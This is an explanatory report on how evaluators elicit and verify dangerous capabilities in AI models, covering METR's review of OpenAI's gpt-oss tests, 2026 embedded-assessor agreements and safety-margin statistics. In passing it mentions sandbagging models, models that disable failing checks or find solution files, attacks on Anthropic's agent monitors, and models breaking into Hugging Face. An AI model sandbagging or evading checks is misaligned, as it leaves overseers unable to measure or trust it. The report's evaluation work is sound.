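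The weak point is that a developer could follow every instruction and still choose training settings that teach the model very little. The evaluator could check for this by adding a harmless task on which training is known to help, such as using an unusual answer format. If the model doesn't improve on that task, the training run probably went wrong. This check would miss a developer that trained the model well on the harmless task and badly on the dangerous one, so the evaluator should also ask for the training records.

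### How METR reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning

METR's 2025 work on gpt-oss is a detailed public example of an evaluator checking a developer's fine-tuning instead of repeating it. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious group could train the model to reach the company's "High" capability level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. METR examined OpenAI's method for answering that question, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

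OpenAI limited METR to recommending better elicitation or additional tests. Each recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry it out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. The time limit kept the advice practical, but it ruled out slow work such as commissioning hundreds of expert demonstrations.

METR and the other outside reviewers received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of a trained model at work. The transcripts and preliminary results came from o4-mini, because OpenAI used that model to try out the method. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions.

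METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

- check the test on mistakes in published laboratory procedures for errors
- train the model on data that more closely resembled that test
- show how scores rise as the model uses more computation to answer
- state what computing power, skill and data the attacker would have
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures of ability
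- publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached the High level

METR concentrated on the laboratory test because o3 had beaten the expert score on OpenAI's other three biology tests, so the result on this one could decide whether a model counted as High. Checking it was worthwhile because an earlier version had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and retested all the models. OpenAI also had o3 insert errors into laboratory procedures to create the extra training data.

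OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, and the difference is probably the recommendation on criteria, which METR considered only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. The review therefore did more to improve the training than to widen the range of dangers OpenAI tested for.

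The remaining dispute was about how OpenAI would interpret the scores. OpenAI first told METR that it uses a holistic process to decide whether a model is High. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. METR could therefore judge whether the experiment would give a meaningful score, but could not tell what score would have changed OpenAI's decision.

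A reviewer who works from documents can't see everything that affects the score either. A description of the data doesn't show whether individual examples are good, and a few transcripts may not reveal that training stopped too early. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost a way to see how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice.

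The review was still useful given how few resources it took. METR needed no computing cluster or biology data of its own, and it persuaded OpenAI to improve the experiment before releasing the model. The review is good evidence that the method was reasonable, but weaker evidence that OpenAI carried it out as well as an attacker might.

### What the 2026 agreements include

In 2026, evaluators began working inside the companies. METR did the first such assessment in March. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the model involved.

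Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work on company equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

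It is unclear from that description whether METR can use helpful-only versions of a model or fine-tune it. Anthropic uses helpful-only versions in its own risk tests, so equal access would plausibly include them. Fine-tuning is less certain, because access to a company's tools may not include permission to start a training run.

OpenAI's terms are more specific. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's general list of what they may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. The list doesn't mention helpful-only versions or fine-tuning.

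The terms for the individual assessors leave some room for both:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can use selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, and tools and computing power for their own tests.
- METR can choose its own "elicitation experiments" on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the access that OpenAI describes is for sampling from checkpoints, not training them.
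- Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal one, and can read their raw reasoning.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

A checkpoint from before refusal training might behave much like a helpful-only version, so some assessors may have equivalent access under a different name. Goodfire's work also appears to use more than the black-box access that most outsiders have had. But none of these terms guarantees that an assessor can train a model on a dangerous task.

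The agreements also have a different purpose from a misuse test. Apollo Research and METR are looking mainly for models that work against their developer, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. These assessors need to see how a model behaves during training and inside the company, whereas an evaluator testing what a thief could do with the weights needs to change the model. A later agreement could allow the same offices and computers to be used for both.

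Critics object that OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* agrees that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If OpenAI agreed to a fine-tuning experiment on the same terms, the assessor's budget would no longer be the main obstacle.

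Control over publication could still limit the value of such an experiment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies have sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they fear losing trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

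METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive unpublished data, far more than OpenAI had shown it about gpt-oss.

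Transluce accepted a stricter condition, under which it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A version trained for a dangerous capability test would never go on sale, so Transluce couldn't publish the scores. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still see them, because it receives Transluce's full findings.

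## What can a protocol ask for when no fine-tuning is done?

A protocol can reduce the harm from under-elicitation without requiring fine-tuning for every model. It can have testers start with prompting, stop if the model does something dangerous, and keep testing if it doesn't. It can also add a safety margin to a low score, make evaluators disclose how they got the score, or have another team check it later.

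### Cheap tests first

If a prompted model completes a dangerous task, as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's cyber tests, testers don't need to fine-tune it to show that it can. If the model fails, they still don't know whether it is capable of the task.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework that follows a similar order. The company runs in-depth tests, which include fine-tuning, only if preliminary tests "cannot rule out proficiency in hazardous capabilities". A low score on a lightly prompted test could therefore end the investigation when more elicitation would matter most. The assessment gave the company half marks on elicitation, partly because the company hadn't linked its methods to what attackers might do.

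A quick test can rule out a danger if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science students score 60 percent. A model that scores lower probably lacks an expert's skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of danger because real laboratory work is harder. Testers still have to check that the model didn't score low because it refused, misread the format or sandbagged.

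Rare harms are much more difficult to rule out. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful help once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing none in 500 attempts is

$$0.999^{500} \approx 61\%$$

and testers would need about 3,000 attempts to reduce it to 5 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this. Below a certain rate of harm, no clean result from a limited number of independent attempts is informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. It is an open question whether testers can escape this limit by adapting their methods as they go. Fine-tuning might help by making a rare success common enough to see.

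Testers should check successes too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may find answers online, disable checks that they fail, or discover solution files in the test environment. In its elicitation guidelines, METR recommends changing and rerunning a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or if people find the task much easier than before. Without this limit, a developer could dismiss any alarming result as a mistake.

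Testing in this order saves the cost of fine-tuning models that are already clearly dangerous, and it keeps testers from treating one failure as final. Models that fail the first test still go through both stages, and the fine-tuning may then fall just before a planned release. A developer could skip that stage by deciding, after seeing the results, that a weak first test was enough. To prevent this, the protocol should specify in advance which results end the testing.

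### Adding a safety margin

If testers stop after a failure, they can add a safety margin for capability they may have missed. In METR's example protocol for autonomous abilities, evaluators run the model on a set of tasks and combine the results into a single score. They apply the margin by adjusting that score for further elicitation, then compare it with a danger threshold. Adding a margin is one way to follow the US guide's advice to account for attackers' greater resources.

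METR's score is a time horizon, which expresses the model's ability as the length of the tasks it can manage, measured in human working time. METR sorts the tasks into levels, with tasks at each level about four times as long as those at the level below. Adding up the model's success rates across the levels gives $L$, and the horizon in hours is

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}$$

A model with success rates of 100, 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent on the first five levels, and zero above them, has an $L$ of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If further elicitation raised its success rates on the fourth and fifth levels by 26 percentage points each, the horizon would double to 3.5 hours.

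METR's margin depends on what the developer plans to do. It has to allow for fine-tuning by others if the developer plans to publish the weights, and for the effect of the extra training if the developer plans to train a larger model. METR (2025) posted a framework text, based on the EU Code, that calls for "appropriate safety margins" without giving a number.

### How the margin can change the verdict

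The following example is invented. A protocol treats a model as dangerous if it can complete 50 percent of a certain kind of task. With prompting alone, the model completes 35 out of 100 independent tasks. The 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 9.3 \text{ points}$$

| Safety margin | Adjusted score | 95 percent interval | Compared with the 50 percent threshold |
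|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 26 to 44% | Below |
| 10 points | 45% | 36 to 54% | Uncertain |
| 26 points | 61% | 52 to 70% | Above |

With a margin of 10 points, the adjusted score is below the threshold, but the interval extends above it. If the safety argument needs 95 percent confidence, METR lets evaluators either treat the model as above the threshold or repeat the tests until the whole interval lies below it, with a statistical correction for stopping early. The correction matters because a developer that repeats a test until it passes may have passed by luck.

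Repeating the same 100 tasks would reduce the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks. If the model still scored 35 percent on a set of about 350 tasks, the margin of error would fall to 5 points, just enough to put the interval below the threshold.

The 26-point margin is the gain from OpenAI's training of GPT-4, as measured in METR's experiment, and the 10-point margin is slightly more than METR's own scaffolding added. The 10-point margin is the better guide for a finished model, but adding 16 points, the upper end of METR's estimate, would raise the invented model's score to 51 percent.

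### Why a margin may not fit another model

A gain in percentage points depends on where the model started. GPT-4's rise from 5 to 30 percent multiplied its odds of success by about eight. Multiplying the invented model's odds by eight would raise its success rate from 35 to 81 percent, whereas adding 26 points would raise it only to 61. METR's experiment doesn't show which method better predicts another model's gain.

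METR's choice of tasks may have exaggerated the gains. But the tasks were not specifically about dangerous abilities, which METR thinks may have more room for easy improvement because OpenAI had not already trained for them. A margin of 10 points would have been more than enough for gpt-oss after its biology training, but far too little for Oak, the sandbagging model that gained about 35 points from one demonstration.

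Forecasts don't yet provide a better estimate of the margin. In work for SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods improve. They concluded that the data were insufficient and called for experiments on dangerous capabilities and on how well different enhancements combine. For now, the best basis for a margin is probably a recent, similar model that testers have both prompted and fine-tuned on the same tasks.

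Setting a margin for attacks by a state is even harder. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateur attackers but may not match states, whose true abilities are classified. They add that states may have easier ways to reach their goals unless the AI system is well beyond human ability.

Adding a margin takes testers almost no work and makes them less likely to clear a dangerous model, but it can seriously harm a developer if it leads to restrictions on a harmless one. The margin is also easy to manipulate. If a model scored 35 percent and the threshold is 50, anyone who knows this can let the model pass by choosing a margin of less than 15 points. Evaluators should therefore set and explain the margin before they see the score. A developer that considers the margin too large can fine-tune the model and use the measured gain instead.

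### Disclosing the elicitation

A published score is easier to judge when readers know how hard the testers tried. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Three of them cover elicitation, and to meet them fully a report has to explain:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested and, if it was not the released one, how much the two differ in ability
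- which safeguards were active, how hard the evaluators tried to get past them, and how far refusals affected the results
- how the evaluators designed the prompts and sampled answers, which tools and scaffolds they used, and what limits they set on time and text

If the evaluators fine-tuned the model, they also have to describe the dataset. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to state that they did no fine-tuning, so if a report omits the subject, readers may not know whether any was done. A protocol that allows prompting-only testing should require that statement.

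Other criteria help readers interpret a low score. Evaluators should report the score's uncertainty, the results under other test conditions, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They should also predict how much performance might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if the developer will publish the weights.

A reader can compare the elicitation with what the relevant attackers could do, then check whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that scores 47.3 percent in the standard test. It scores 52.6 percent with a better scaffold, and 63.7 percent with more resources and the best of five attempts. The score hadn't levelled off, so a reader shouldn't take 47.3 percent as the model's limit.

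*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No company gave full details of elicitation or specified what results would have disproved its conclusions. The three reports came out before STREAM did, so reporting may have improved since.

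In one of their examples, the answer format changed how two models compared. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picked one answer per question. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but readers could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

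Companies may withhold details that could help attackers or competitors. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, limits the sharing of in-depth evaluation methods to trusted networks. Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent party that publicly vouches for the work. Outside reviews of developers' experiments, such as METR's of the gpt-oss tests, could provide this assurance.

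Disclosure takes little effort, since many of the STREAM criteria need only a few sentences to meet, and it helps readers tell a hurried test from a thorough one. But it doesn't improve the test itself. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluations it describes are badly flawed.

An evaluator could also try several configurations and report only the one with the most convenient score. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to record the settings they discarded as well as those they used. It also considers preregistration (approving the experiments and a draft report of the results before work on the model begins) best practice.

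### Checking the score afterwards

METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Another team can test this claim by trying to beat the score. The declaration covers only methods that would predictably produce a large improvement. METR doesn't expect evaluators to rule out every gain, because one of 100 untried strategies might happen to work.

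If a developer's team works for a month without greatly improving the model, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else could do so without a large effort. But the team may have missed an easy trick, and progress in the field could make the improvement easier later.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither agent seemed to outperform the default scaffolds in measurements of Opus 4.5's and GPT-5's time horizons. This is some evidence that METR hadn't missed an easy gain from a better scaffold, but it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would have added.

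To check that directly, evaluators can fine-tune the model on one sample of tasks and compare it with the prompted model on another. In a second invented example, the prompted model solves 14 of 40 tasks and the fine-tuned model solves 16. The fine-tuned model solves five tasks that the prompted one failed, but fails three that the prompted one solved. The gain is 5 points, with a 95 percent margin of error of

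$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{(5+3) - 2^2/40}}{40} \approx 14 \text{ points}$$

The true gain could therefore be as high as 19 points, enough to take a model from 35 percent to above a threshold of 50 percent. With 160 tasks and the same pattern of results, the margin of error would be about 7 points, and evaluators could rule out a gain of 15. With a small fine-tuning sample, evaluators can detect a large improvement but can't show that prompting came close to the limit.

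METR designed its protocol to take less than a month and cost less than $2 million, and having another team repeat all of it could cost about as much again. A cheaper option is for an outsider to read the transcripts of the final test and check that the evaluators explained every failure and tried to fix the important ones that had already appeared in practice runs. Evaluators can also test their whole procedure in advance on a password-locked model, to see whether the procedure recovers an ability they know the model has.

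A developer could undermine a later check by choosing an inexperienced team, giving it too little time, or picking tasks on which the model has little room to improve. An independent body should therefore choose the team and draw the sample at random. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the check also has to happen before release.

METR also suggests measuring how well agents perform in the future and comparing the results with the evaluators' projections. Records of how far those projections fell short would give later evaluators better evidence for setting safety margins.
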